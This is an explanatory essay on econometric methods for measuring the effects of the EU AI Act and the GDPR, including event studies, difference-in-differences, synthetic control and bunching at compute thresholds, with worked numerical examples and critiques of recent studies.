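Evaluators can at least show readers more than one date. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) plots monthly venture deals with lines marking the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and the date it began to apply in 2018.

### Reading an event-study plot

An event-study plot shows when two groups moved apart. (In finance, "event study" usually means a study of share prices around a piece of news, like the IMF paper.) Instead of one estimate for the whole period after the law, the evaluator calculates a gap for each period, relative to a reference period:

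gap in period k = (regulated in k − comparison in k) − (regulated in reference − comparison in reference)

The plot has time on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, with a confidence interval around each point. The gap in the reference period is always zero because the formula subtracts that period's gap from itself.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses this method to study the release of ChatGPT. It compares the number of new firms in parts of cities with high and low exposure to AI. Its reference period is the quarter just before the release. The model controls for anything that affected a whole city in a given quarter, such as a local recession. If the trends were parallel, the points before the release should be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Points after the release that differ clearly from zero would then be evidence of an effect.

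Anticipation makes the plot harder to read. In the scenario where firms hold back, with year −1 as the reference, the gaps from year −3 to year 1 are +10, +10, 0, −10 and −10. With year −2 as the reference, they are 0, 0, −10, −20 and −20, so the whole line moves down by 10 but keeps its shape. The point where the line bends is therefore a safer guide than its height after the law. Here the line is flat until year −2 and then falls, which fits firms that react a year ahead. If it had fallen steadily since long before the proposal, that would suggest the groups were already diverging for other reasons.

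A flat line before the event is only mildly reassuring if the confidence intervals are wide. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) tests four designs that use yearly data and treat November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as the event. Three failed because the trends before the event already differed too much. The fourth passed, but not comfortably, with a p-value of 0.10, meaning that differences at least as large would appear about one time in ten even if the trends were parallel.

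Researchers can also easily mistake an existing trend for anticipation. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) test whether AI patents in the EU followed the AI Act itself or the policy signals that came before it. They regress patents on a cumulative count of the EU's AI policy documents, 17 in all, and an indicator for the period after the Act's proposal. The count strongly predicts patents and the indicator does not, so they conclude that inventors responded to the signals.

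But a cumulative count of policy documents can only go up, and AI patents were rising fast in the same years because the technology had started to work. The regression removes steady growth but not acceleration, so it could have produced the same result even if the documents had no effect on inventors. One check would be whether the EU's documents predict American AI patents equally well. If they do, the correlation probably just reflects the rapid growth in AI during those years.

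Tomić and Dragičević also tried a false date three years before the proposal, and they interpret the effect they found as anticipation. Anticipation is possible, since the Commission published an AI strategy in 2018, but an effect at a false date is normally a warning that the comparison is unsound.

The headline comparison is between AI patents in 2021 and the average for 2016 to 2020. They were 98 per cent higher in the EU, 79 per cent higher in the United States and 102 per cent higher in the rest of the world. The Act was only proposed in 2021, so many of that year's patents must describe inventions made before the proposal. The figures show that the EU was not falling behind the United States in AI patents at that point, but we can learn very little about the Act from them.

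### Two studies that date the Act from its proposal

Two other early studies also count effects from April 2021, and their results seem to conflict. One finds no lasting change in medical AI, while the other finds that the EU fell behind in new AI start-ups.

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compare approvals of AI medical devices, new patent filings and venture capital for young healthcare AI firms before and after the Act was proposed in 2021, within a six-year window. Their data come from the US Food and Drug Administration, the OECD, the Health AI Register and the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database. They find no sustained, statistically significant change except in the OECD data, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. This difference is weak evidence of an effect because it may have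 existed before 2021.

The result is believable, but any other result for approvals would be surprising. Medical devices take years to develop, so many of those approved soon after the Commission published its proposal in April 2021 were already well into development by then. The Act's high-risk duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

Another law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, began to apply on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the proposal. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* lists eight ways the regulation holds back medical software, including demands for more clinical trials and a shortage of the bodies that certify devices. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* reports anecdotal evidence that companies responded by seeking approval in the United States first.

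If approvals in the EU had fallen after April 2021, nobody could have said whether the Medical Device Regulation or the proposed AI Act was responsible. They did not fall significantly, which raises doubts about the data. Either the Medical Device Regulation did less damage than manufacturers say, or these counts are too coarse to detect the effect of a law in force, in which case they could hardly detect the effect of a proposal. The study therefore supports the claim that the proposal caused no large, visible break in medical AI, but not that the Act is harmless to it.

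The other study, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano from December 2025, applies difference-in-differences to data from Crunchbase, a commercial company database, on more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. After April 2021, AI start-up formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States. The result held up in several robustness checks, including some that included the rest of the world. The thesis attributes the decline to uncertainty about the rules and to expected compliance costs.

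The thesis also found that the GDPR, a binding law with heavy fines, had only a slight and temporary effect on AI start-ups, while the draft AI Act had a robust effect years before it would apply. This difference could be real, since the AI Act is aimed directly at AI firms. But we would also expect to see it if something else had affected European start-ups after 2021.

### Other explanations for the gap

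The two studies may both be right, because they measure different things. Founding a company is a quick decision that news can change, whereas approval of a medical device comes at the end of a long process. Medical AI firms were also used to strict regulation, so another law may have worried them less than it worried software founders.

Part of the start-up gap could come from the database. Crunchbase often lists a company only after it raises money or attracts press, so the most recent years are always incomplete. This biases the comparison only if the delay differs between regions. Suppose 1,000 AI start-ups open in each region in 2023, and Crunchbase includes 600 of the American ones and 500 of the European ones when researchers download the data. The EU then appears to be 17 per cent behind when there is no difference. Researchers can check for this by downloading the data again a few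 years later and seeing whether the gap for the same founding years has shrunk. Late entry should matter most for 2022 and 2023, so a gap that was already large in 2021 would be harder to explain this way.

Higher interest rates could also explain the gap. Central banks in Europe and the United States raised rates steeply from 2022, which made investors less willing to fund young companies. This explains the gap only if it hurt European start-ups more, which is plausible because they have less venture capital to draw on. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, venture capital for AI in the EU has still not risen above its 2021 level. The AI Act was therefore proposed in an exceptionally good year for funding, and a later decline was likely even without it. Comparing AI start-ups with other software start-ups in the same region would help separate the two effects,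 since higher interest rates should hurt both groups, while the AI Act should mainly hurt AI start-ups.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. AI now attracts nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), and many of the leading AI companies are American. If the boom produced thousands of extra start-ups in the United States, the EU would fall behind even if regulation had deterred no European founders. The thesis's comparisons with the rest of the world count somewhat against this explanation, since a purely American boom should not make the EU look weak next to other countries. Ending the data in October 2022 would be a cleaner test, because ChatGPT could not have caused a gap that already existed by then.

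Adding a control for ChatGPT would not solve the problem, because ChatGPT changed the law as well as the market. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, and Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Mazzini blames the timing of ChatGPT for some of the Act's problems. A founder in 2021 could react only to the draft rules on bans, high-risk systems and transparency, while a founder in 2023 also had to consider rules for the models behind chatbots. An average over both years therefore mixes reactions to two different drafts. Because the data end in 2023, before the Act took effect, the thesis measures only the effects of anticipating the law.

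The pattern across sectors may be the best evidence against the thesis's interpretation. Most medical AI is high-risk, according to HealthAI, while most other AI start-ups would have almost no duties under the Act. If expected compliance costs were keeping founders away, the effect should be strongest in fields like medicine. Yet Graham and Nur Akcan found no sustained change in medical AI patents, which respond sooner than approvals. This is not decisive, because founders may not have known in 2021 which category they would fall into. Researchers could test the interpretation by comparing Crunchbase start-ups whose products the draft treated as high-risk, such as hiring software, with those whose products it left unregulated, such as video games. If both groups declined equally, the Act is probably not the main reason.

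## Finding a comparison group when the law reaches across borders

The thesis on AI start-ups compared the EU with the United States and the rest of the world. Such a comparison gives the right answer only if the law doesn't affect the outside group. EU technology laws often do affect it, because they bind foreign firms that serve Europeans, and they influence many others.

### How the AI Act affects firms elsewhere

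*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), drawing on evidence from four African countries, describes four kinds of exposure outside the EU. The Act may apply to a firm directly. A European customer may write the Act's requirements into a contract, or buy only from suppliers who can show how they govern their AI. A regulated firm, such as a bank, may face scrutiny of its AI even when it is unclear whether the Act applies. An evaluator who removes only the firms the Act legally covers will therefore leave affected firms in the comparison group.

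Global companies may also follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes this "de facto" effect from the "de jure" effect, in which governments copy EU law. The de facto effect is likely when firms can't easily do without the EU market and can't cheaply separate their EU product from the rest. Both effects followed the GDPR. Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and dozens of countries, including Brazil and India, have since passed privacy laws. A Brazilian firm might have been a fair comparison in 2018, but not after Brazil's own law began to apply.

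The AI Act may not have the same influence. Crum doubts it will, partly because AI's risks are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technologies and its market may be less concentrated. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for a response on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. They searched more than 4.2 million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million descriptions of changes, mostly up to early September 2026. Only about 1,500 of these records mentioned the Act, and many of those were about who is responsible for complying rather than how to comply. This is only weak evidence against a large worldwide response, because a developer can label AI-generated images without naming the law that requires it.

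European start-ups rely on American investors, according to NBER, so capital that leaves the EU may end up in the comparison group. Companies can also withhold products from the EU. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) mentions that Meta declined to release an advanced model there, citing regulatory uncertainty.

### Which way spillovers push the estimate

A spillover is an effect of the law on the group that was meant to be unaffected. Difference-in-differences subtracts it along with everything else that happened to that group:

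estimate = effect on the regulated group − effect on the comparison group

Suppose the AI Act reduces the number of new AI products in the EU by 10. If American firms comply worldwide and the United States loses 4 products as a result, the estimate is −10 − (−4), or −6, which understates the reduction. If instead some firms move from the EU to the United States, which gains 5 products, the estimate is −10 − 5, or −15, which overstates the reduction because each product that moved counts twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain.

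Both kinds of spillover can happen together. The United States would then gain 1 product on balance and the estimate would be −11, which is nearly right only because the two spillovers happen to nearly cancel. But an evaluator who can rule out one kind knows the direction of the error. Hospitals, for example, can't move abroad to escape a rule on diagnostic software, so if foreign hospitals also became more cautious, an estimate of −6 understates the harm.

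Researchers can sometimes measure the spillover, the law's effect on the comparison group, directly. For example, they can open the same chatbot from Paris and Toronto and check whether the Canadian version changed when the European one did. If they can estimate the size of the spillover, they can add it to the measured difference between the two groups. A difference of −6 and a spillover of −4 would give a full effect of −10.

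Researchers should decide whose loss they want to measure. If the EU loses 10 products but 5 of them move to the United States, the world loses only 5. The EU figure matters to someone worried about Europe's AI industry, and the world figure matters to someone asking whether the law reduces innovation overall.

### Other events in Europe

The AI Act covers the whole EU at once, so even without spillovers, any other event that hits only Europe in the same years will be counted as an effect of the law. Suppose the Act reduces the number of products in the EU by 10, and a rise in European energy prices reduces it by another 7. The estimated effect of the Act is then −17 instead of −10. A larger sample of firms only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number, because higher energy prices affect all the European firms in the sample. Johnson notes that a large economic shock to the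 EU after May 2018 would similarly bias many of the GDPR studies he reviews.

The error can also go the other way. Tomić and Dragičević point out that the EU paired the AI Act with industrial policy, including the Chips Act, a €43 billion programme for semiconductors, so they interpret their AI results as the effect of regulation and subsidies together. They found that AI patents grew quickly in the EU, but this could have happened even if the law did harm, because the subsidies could have offset it.

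### Two comparison groups that bracket the truth

One remedy is to use two comparison groups that probably bias the estimate in opposite directions. In the earlier example, funding for EU start-ups grew from 100 to 110. Suppose start-up funding grew from 100 to 130 in a country with abundant venture capital, and from 100 to 112 in one where capital is scarce. The two estimates of the law's effect are then −20 and −2. The true effect lies between them if EU funding would have grown by between 12 and 30 without the law.

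*Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2019) proves a result of this kind for two comparison groups, one that starts below the regulated group and one that starts above it. The proof assumes that some hidden factor, such as access to capital, is lowest in one comparison group, highest in the other and intermediate in the regulated group. Ye, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A Negative Correlation Strategy for Bracketing in Difference-in-Differences*, make a weaker assumption, that without the law the regulated group's change in every period would have been between the changes in the other two groups. The groups' levels don't matter.

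An event that affects only Europe can break this assumption. If high energy prices would have held the EU to 105 without the law, the law's true effect is 110 − 105, or +5, which is outside the range. Spillovers can also shift the range. If worldwide compliance held back both comparison groups by 4, the correct range is −24 to −6 rather than −20 to −2.

Evaluators shouldn't be reassured just because several comparison groups produce similar estimates. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) stresses that the groups must all represent the same untreated state, and that a neighbouring country may share the policy's spillovers. Estimates based on Norway and Switzerland might match exactly because both countries follow the EU.

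### The same firms a year earlier

Another option is to compare firms with themselves. Johnson describes a study of website traffic that used the same websites in the previous year as the comparison group. Suppose visits fell by 12 per cent between April and July 2018 and by 5 per cent between the same months of 2017. The estimated effect of the GDPR would be a fall of 7 percentage points.

Comparing traffic in 2018 with traffic in 2017 removes the usual seasonal pattern, and enforcement in 2018 could not have affected visits in 2017. But the comparison assumes that traffic would have followed the same pattern in both years without the law, and any change caused by other events in the summer of 2018 would be mistaken for an effect of the law. Firms may also have started preparing by 2017. The method works for only a year, because from May 2019 the comparison year also falls under the law.

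The assumption is hard to defend for AI. Use of AI products may grow much faster one year than the year before simply because a better model came out.

### A weighted blend of other countries

When no single country resembles the EU, an evaluator can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several countries. The evaluator chooses weights that make the average match the EU as closely as possible in the years before the law. The difference between the EU and the average in the years after it is the estimated effect.

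One of the best-known examples is a study of German reunification in 1990. Abadie (2021), who developed the method with colleagues, reports that the study's synthetic West Germany was 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent the United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands. Readers can see which countries make up the counterfactual. Researchers can also publish the weights before the law takes effect, so they can't choose weights that give the result they want.

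Abadie also sets out what the method requires. The effect must be large compared with the outcome's normal ups and downs, the comparison countries must not have adopted a similar law, and nobody can have reacted to the law in advance, unless the evaluator moves the start date back. Spillovers make comparison countries hard to choose, because the countries most similar to the regulated one are often its neighbours, which the policy is also most likely to affect.

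The size of the resulting error depends on the weights, as Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, show. If only one country in the blend is affected and the match is otherwise perfect:

estimate = true effect − (weight of the affected country × spillover on it)

If the true effect is −10 and a country with a weight of 0.42 in the comparison group has a spillover of −4, the estimate is −10 + 1.68, or about −8.3. Dropping the affected country removes this error but can make the comparison group a much worse match. Without Austria in the comparison group, the estimated effect of German reunification was on average about 42 per cent more negative than with Di Stefano and Mellace's correction.

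Their correction keeps the affected country and builds a second blend for it. Suppose the neighbour makes up 40 per cent of the EU's blend, and the EU makes up 50 per cent of the neighbour's. The two estimates are:

- **EU:** −10 − 0.4 × (−4) = −8.4
- **Neighbour:** −4 − 0.5 × (−10) = +1

The neighbour seems to have gained because half of its blend is the EU, which lost even more. The evaluator knows both weights and both estimates, so she can solve two equations for the two true effects, −10 for the EU and −4 for the neighbour.

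The correction assumes that the evaluator knows which countries are affected, can build a good blend for each, and has some unaffected countries left. If firms apply the AI Act worldwide, there may be no unaffected countries. Without any, the equations have no unique solution, because an extra loss of 3 in every country would leave all the estimates unchanged.

Tomić and Dragičević used synthetic control to study patents. For the AI Act, they compared the EU with a weighted blend of the United States (50 per cent), the United Kingdom (22 per cent), South Korea (19 per cent) and Switzerland (10 per cent). The EU's outcome for core AI patents was 3.8 percentage points above the blend's. To test whether that gap was unusual, they repeated the calculation for each of the 11 other countries as if it had been regulated. The EU ranked seventh of 12, so its gap was not unusual. The study also had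 only one year of data after 2021, the date they chose for the law.

With only 12 places, the test could not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because even the most extreme rank gives a p-value of 1/12, or 0.08. For the GDPR, the EU came 4.6 points below its blend and ranked third, which gives a p-value of 0.25. That ranking treated Norway and the United Kingdom as unregulated, although Norway applies the GDPR and the United Kingdom was still an EU member in 2018. Neither country was part of the blend, which was 70 per cent the United States and 30 per cent Japan.

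### Comparing firms by exposure

An exposure design compares firms that the law affects a lot with firms that it affects less, so it does not need unaffected firms. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used this approach with data from 2011 to 2020 to estimate the GDPR's effect on 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU.

The researchers defined exposure as the share of an industry's consumer sales that went to EU consumers in 2010, calculated separately for each country. Using 2010 sales matters because firms could not yet have changed their markets in response to the GDPR. They tested whether profits and sales changed more in highly exposed industries from 2018. They controlled for fixed differences between firms, shocks to a country's whole technology, manufacturing or mining sector in a given year, and worldwide shocks to narrower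 industries.

A slump in Europe would also hurt the firms that sell most there, so the researchers controlled for growth in the EU industries that each foreign industry traded with. They left out EU firms because European growth and the performance of European firms affect each other.

Across all sectors, the estimated effects on profits and sales were not significant. In information and communications technology, one standard deviation more exposure, or about 4.7 percentage points more in the share of sales going to EU consumers, was associated with a 2.1 per cent fall in profits (standard error 0.7) and no significant change in sales. The 2.1 per cent is therefore not the average loss of a technology firm.

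The accounts suggest the cause was compliance costs rather than lost customers. With one standard deviation more exposure, non-recurring expenses rose by about 23 per cent and wage bills by about 11 per cent, while ordinary operating expenses did not change significantly. Firms in industries that imported more digital services from the EU also lost profits, spent more on research and filed more privacy-related patents. Frey and Presidente think the GDPR made data-related services from Europe more expensive.

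For the estimates by firm size, they added EU firms back to the sample, because foreign firms that export to Europe tend to be large. They counted a firm as large if it was above its country's average:

| Measure of size | Effect on profits |
|---|---|
| Sales | No difference between small and large firms |
| Employees | Loss about 2 percentage points greater for small firms |
| Total assets | Significant loss for small firms, no significant effect for large ones |

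Frey and Presidente found no change in sales for either group, whichever measure they used. They conclude that smaller companies bore the main burden, but the evidence is mixed. One measure shows no difference, and finding a significant effect for small firms but not for large ones does not prove that the two effects differ. The database also contains too few small firms, as the researchers acknowledge.

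Several checks support the main result. The researchers found no significant effect in manufacturing or mining, which use less consumer data, or when they pretended that enforcement had begun in any year before 2017. The estimate was negative when they moved the start to 2017 and insignificant when they moved it to 2019, which they interpret as early preparation followed by a recovery.

The test doesn't fully support that interpretation. Each false start date also covers all later years, so a fall in profits that began only in 2018 could make the 2017 estimate negative. The 2019 test compares 2019 and 2020 with a baseline that includes 2018, when profits were already lower. It also has much less data, since about 5 per cent of the observations come from 2019 and only 0.3 per cent from 2020. For both reasons, it can't show whether profits recovered.

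The study is also less precise than one would expect from a sample of 276,638 firms, because exposure varies by industry and country, not by firm. A software company with no European customers counts as exposed if its country's software industry sells a lot to Europe. The technology sector has only three sub-industries, so the 31 countries provide at most 93 combinations of industry and country. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the result is causal, because exposed industries may differ in ways they could not observe. Johnson's review also cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues that used trade exposure for almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries and found a fall in sales as well as profits, so the finding that sales held up may depend on the sample.

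Exposure designs also miss costs that all firms share. If the law costs highly exposed firms 7 per cent of their profits and less exposed firms 5 per cent, the comparison correctly shows that the highly exposed firms lost 2 percentage points more, but it misses the 5 per cent that both groups lost.

### Countries that adopt similar laws at different dates

Once other countries copy a law, they can no longer serve as a comparison group without it. But if countries adopt similar laws in different years, evaluators can compare early adopters with countries that have not yet adopted one. An event that happens only in Europe in one year then distorts the results less, because most adoptions happen elsewhere or at other times.

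The usual regression for such data, with a fixed effect for each country and each year, can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose country A adopts a law in 2020 and country B adopts it in 2022. AI launches in A are 10 lower in 2021 and 30 lower in 2022 than they would have been without the law. In B, they are 5 lower in 2022. The regression partly uses A as a comparison for B, although A is already regulated. Between 2021 and 2022, the law reduces launches by 5 in B and by a further 20 in A, so this comparison gives −5 − (−20) = +15. The law appears to increase launches, although it reduced them in both countries.

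*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* calls these "forbidden" comparisons and warns that they can give the overall estimate the opposite sign from every individual effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each adopter only with countries that have not yet adopted the law, then averaging the results with weights they choose.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied laws that restrict sending personal data abroad, which 63 countries in their data adopted between 2010 and 2024. On average, adopters gained about 0.8 data centres a year, but the standard error was 1.2, so the true effect could be zero or negative. In countries with above-median GDP, the gain was about 1.2 a year and statistically significant.

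They also tested for spillovers by checking whether data centre openings changed in the rest of a country's region when it adopted a law, and found no change. But as they acknowledge, the test can't detect a move from the EU to the United States, because the two are in different regions. This gap is serious because a law that makes firms process data at home may bring in data centres that they would otherwise have built on another continent. Each of these would count twice, as a gain in the country with the law and a loss in the comparison group.

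This design is further limited for the EU's own laws because all member states adopt an EU regulation together, providing one event rather than 27. The estimate therefore mostly measures the effects of other countries' laws, which may be weaker or enforced differently. AI laws also vary a lot in content. New York's law covers hiring audits and California's covers training data, so averaging their effects would tell us little about the AI Act.

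### A hiring tool and a frontier model

The right design depends on how easily a company can separate its European product from the rest. Compare a recruitment tool whose maker sells only in Europe with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, that its developer sells worldwide:

| Design | Hiring tool sold only in Europe | Frontier model sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside comparison, single or bracketing | Works if the outside firms sell only at home | Fails, because customers elsewhere use the same model |
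| Same firm a year earlier | Weak, because effects arrive slowly | Weak, because models change too much in a year |
| Synthetic control | Possible with long records for each country | Fails for the model itself |
| Exposure to the EU market | Fails, because exposure is always 100 per cent | Weak, because there are few developers |
| Staggered adoption | Possible once several countries have similar hiring laws | Fails if one country's law changes the model everywhere |

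Software from American vendors that serve only American employers would be a good comparison for the hiring tool. These vendors have little reason to follow the AI Act, but the evaluator should exclude those whose customers must comply with New York's audit law. A year-on-year comparison around December 2027 would show little effect, because tools already on the market are exempt.

Events in Europe can still distort the comparison. A weak job market, for example, would reduce demand for recruitment software with or without the law. The evaluator can account for this using business software that the high-risk rules don't cover, such as basic accounting programs. Suppose that, relative to the United States, EU sales of hiring tools fall by 17 and EU sales of accounting software fall by 7. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −10 as the estimated effect of the law. This assumes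 that the weak economy hurt both kinds of software equally, which is doubtful if employers cut recruitment before they cut accounting.

For the frontier model, evaluators should separate what the developer can vary by region from what it can't. The developer can delay a launch in the EU, switch off a feature there or add a label only for European users. Researchers can compare when the same model became available in Europe and the United States. A longer delay for Europe after the Act would suggest an effect, but other EU laws can also delay launches, and a company that opposes regulation has a reason to blame its delays on the Act.

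Measuring the Act's effect on disclosure may not require a comparison country. Hardly any developer would fill in the European Commission's template for training-data summaries if the Act did not exist, so a count of completed templates before and after the duty applies is good evidence of an effect.

Changes in training are the hardest to evaluate. If a developer makes its model safer because of the Act, users in Chicago get the safer model too, and a comparison between Europe and America shows no effect. Evaluators would need the developer's internal records, which might show when the developer decided on the change and whether it had already planned to make it anyway.

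## Using thresholds, exemptions, postponements and uneven enforcement

When the whole world uses the same frontier model, evaluators have no unaffected country to compare Europe with. They can instead compare firms within Europe, because the AI Act affects them differently. A firm's duties depend on how much computing power went into its model, what its product is for and when the product went on sale, and its risk of a fine depends on how active the regulator is. Firms that differ on one of these factors still face the same recessions and energy prices. But firms know the rules and can often choose which group to be in, which can bias the comparison.

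### The compute threshold

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The 2026 amendment did not change the threshold, but the Commission can do so through secondary legislation.

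A threshold like this suggests a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it:

estimated effect = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

Suppose a law makes firms with at least 300 employees test their hiring software. If 30 per cent of firms with 295 to 299 employees run such tests, and 45 per cent of firms with 300 to 304 do, the law's estimated effect on testing is 15 percentage points. The evaluator does not need to compare with another country, because a firm with 299 employees is much like a firm with 300. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else relevant changes at 300 employees and firms do not adjust their headcount to fall on one side of the threshold.

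This design is very unlikely to work for AI models. Few companies train models this large, so there may be only a handful near the threshold. Many developers keep their compute figures private, and an outside estimate that is off by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers can also stop training just below it, at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations for example, to avoid the duties. Those that do may care less about safety than those that continue, so any difference between their models may not be due to the law. Even a perfect comparison would only show the law's effect on models near the threshold, and the most capable models are now far above it.

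Bunching analysis treats firms' control over the number as evidence. If developers keep models below the threshold to avoid the duties, there should be unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above it. The evaluator fits a smooth curve to the counts farther from the threshold and compares its predictions with the counts nearby. Suppose the curve predicts four models just below the threshold and three just above, but the actual counts are six and one. Developers seem to have kept two models below the threshold to avoid the duties. With only seven models, however, six or more would fall below the threshold by chance about one time in eight.

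A model may also fall just below the threshold because its developer found a more efficient way to train it, or because the developer trained it as planned and reported a lower figure. One check is whether models trained before December 2023, when legislators agreed on the main content of the Act, also bunch below 10²⁵. If they do, the Act is probably not the reason for the bunching.

Examining the models one by one would probably be more useful. If a developer cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to 9.8 × 10²⁴ after a memo from its lawyers, that memo would be better evidence than any curve. The AI Office could ask for such documents, but outside researchers would see them only if the developer chose to share them.

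### Listed and unlisted uses

Annex III can cover some of a business's AI systems and not others. It covers AI that rates people's credit but not AI that detects financial fraud, and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. A bank may buy its credit-scoring and fraud-detection software from the same vendor. Evaluators can therefore use difference-in-differences within Europe, with fraud detection as the comparison for credit scoring.

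Evaluators can check whether the credit-scoring and fraud-detection markets developed in parallel before 2021, and whether a similar gap opened between them in countries where vendors have little reason to follow the Act. Spillovers remain a problem, since a vendor may use one quality-management system for both products, or investors may move money from credit scoring to fraud detection.

Relabelling can distort the estimate more. A tool with a use listed in Annex III escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A vendor might therefore start describing a tool that ranks job applicants as one that organises their files. Suppose there are 100 high-risk tools and 100 comparable unlisted ones before the law, and vendors then withdraw 4 of the high-risk tools and relabel 10 as unlisted. The data then contain 86 high-risk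 and 110 unlisted tools, so the estimated effect is (86 − 100) − (110 − 100), or −24, although only 4 tools have been withdrawn.

To correct for relabelling, researchers can classify each existing product by what it did before the law and leave it in that group, whatever the vendor calls it later. For new products, independent assessors can try the tool and classify it without seeing the vendor's classification. If they consider a tool high-risk and the vendor doesn't, the vendor may have relabelled it. Relabelling is itself an effect of the law worth measuring.

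Providers who claim this exemption must enter the product in an EU database and document their reasoning, which authorities can request. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry and no longer requires providers to include a summary of their reasons, so outsiders will be able to count the exemptions but not tell whether they are justified.

Makers of regulated products also have some room to relabel their AI components. According to the European Union, whether an AI component has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines. A component that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. If makers suddenly describe many more features of lifts or toys as conveniences, an evaluator should check whether the features changed or only the descriptions.

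### Launching before the cut-off

High-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt, so two almost identical hiring tools will face different rules if one launches in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. An evaluator could use a regression discontinuity design to compare tools launched just before that date with those launched just after.

The design fails if firms rush to launch before the deadline. Well-organised vendors will probably launch in time, so the tools launched in January may come disproportionately from vendors who were late or badly prepared. The standard test is to count launches per week. A spike in November followed by a gap would show that firms timed their launches to beat the deadline. The evaluator can then leave out the months around the deadline, but must then compare tools from, say, August 2027 with tools from April 2028, and the AI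 models inside them may have improved a lot in between.

A spike in launches could also have ordinary causes, such as a trade fair. Tools intended for public authorities lose their exemption in August 2030, so an early launch exempts them for less than three years. If the exemption is causing the rush, the rush should be weaker for these tools than for tools sold only to private employers.

A significant design change ends the exemption, so vendors have a reason to leave exempt products unchanged after launch. If regulated tools are less biased than exempt ones in 2029, the law may have improved the regulated tools or discouraged vendors from improving the exempt ones. Researchers can look for the second effect by comparing how often vendors redesign the same product inside and outside the EU.

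The duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content allows a cleaner comparison. Generators launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December, so for four months the two groups were on sale under different rules. Providers had little time to bring launches forward to get the later deadline, because the amendment that created it entered into force only six days before the cut-off, although its content was known earlier.

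If the duty works, marks should have been more common in the output of new generators than of old ones between August and December, and the gap should shrink after 2 December. If the gap stays the same, newer generators may simply be better built, or the makers of the old ones may be ignoring the deadline. Running this test now requires images and text saved between August and December.

### The postponement as a test in reverse

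Many critics of the AI Act say that the expected burden of its high-risk rules held back investment. The postponement lets researchers test this claim. If the critics are right, postponing the rules should raise investment, and raise it most in the firms that gained the most relief.

High-risk uses in Annex III gained 16 months to comply and products in Annex I gained 12, while machinery became exempt from most of the Act. Chatbots gained no extra time to meet the requirement that they tell users they are not human. If investment rose equally in hiring software, which is an Annex III use, and in chatbots for online shops, the cause was more likely general enthusiasm for AI than the postponement.

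The expected effect of a postponement on investment is small, however. Suppose a hiring tool will be on sale for eight years from August 2026, and compliance costs €90,000 a year. A 16-month delay saves €120,000 of the €720,000 total, or one-sixth. If the full cost would reduce investment by 12 per cent, and investors respond in proportion, the delay should raise investment by only about 2 per cent, which would be hard to notice in venture capital data.

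The exemption for existing products allows a sharper test. A firm that can launch in mid-2027 avoids the duties as long as it doesn't change the design, while one that won't be ready until 2029 gains nothing from the delay. So among makers of high-risk tools, investment should rise most in firms close to launch. A general AI boom would not obviously produce that pattern, though it could if investors became more impatient for revenue.

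Researchers need to date the delay carefully because investors could react to the Commission's November 2025 proposal long before it became law in July 2026. In the same package, the Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR, which would benefit many of the same firms.

A rise in investment among exactly the firms that gained most from the changes would be good evidence that the burden had mattered, but a flat result would not show that it was harmless. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the EU merely bought time. Investors who agree have little reason to change their plans, even if they think the rules are very expensive. Firms that had already paid for compliance also could not get that money back.

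### Uneven enforcement

A regulator can enforce the same law more actively in some industries than in others. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, used this variation to study data protection in the United Kingdom. They collected 5,783 cases from the regulator's logs for 2012 to mid-2018, all of which ended in action against a business. Most ended in advice or a request for a one-off correction, and only about five a year ended in a fine. The researchers counted the affected firms in each industry and classed the top quarter of industries as highly exposed.

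They then compared these industries with the rest before and after two reforms. From 2015, the regulator could fine firms for serious breaches of electronic marketing rules without proving substantial damage or distress. In 2018, the act that implemented the GDPR raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

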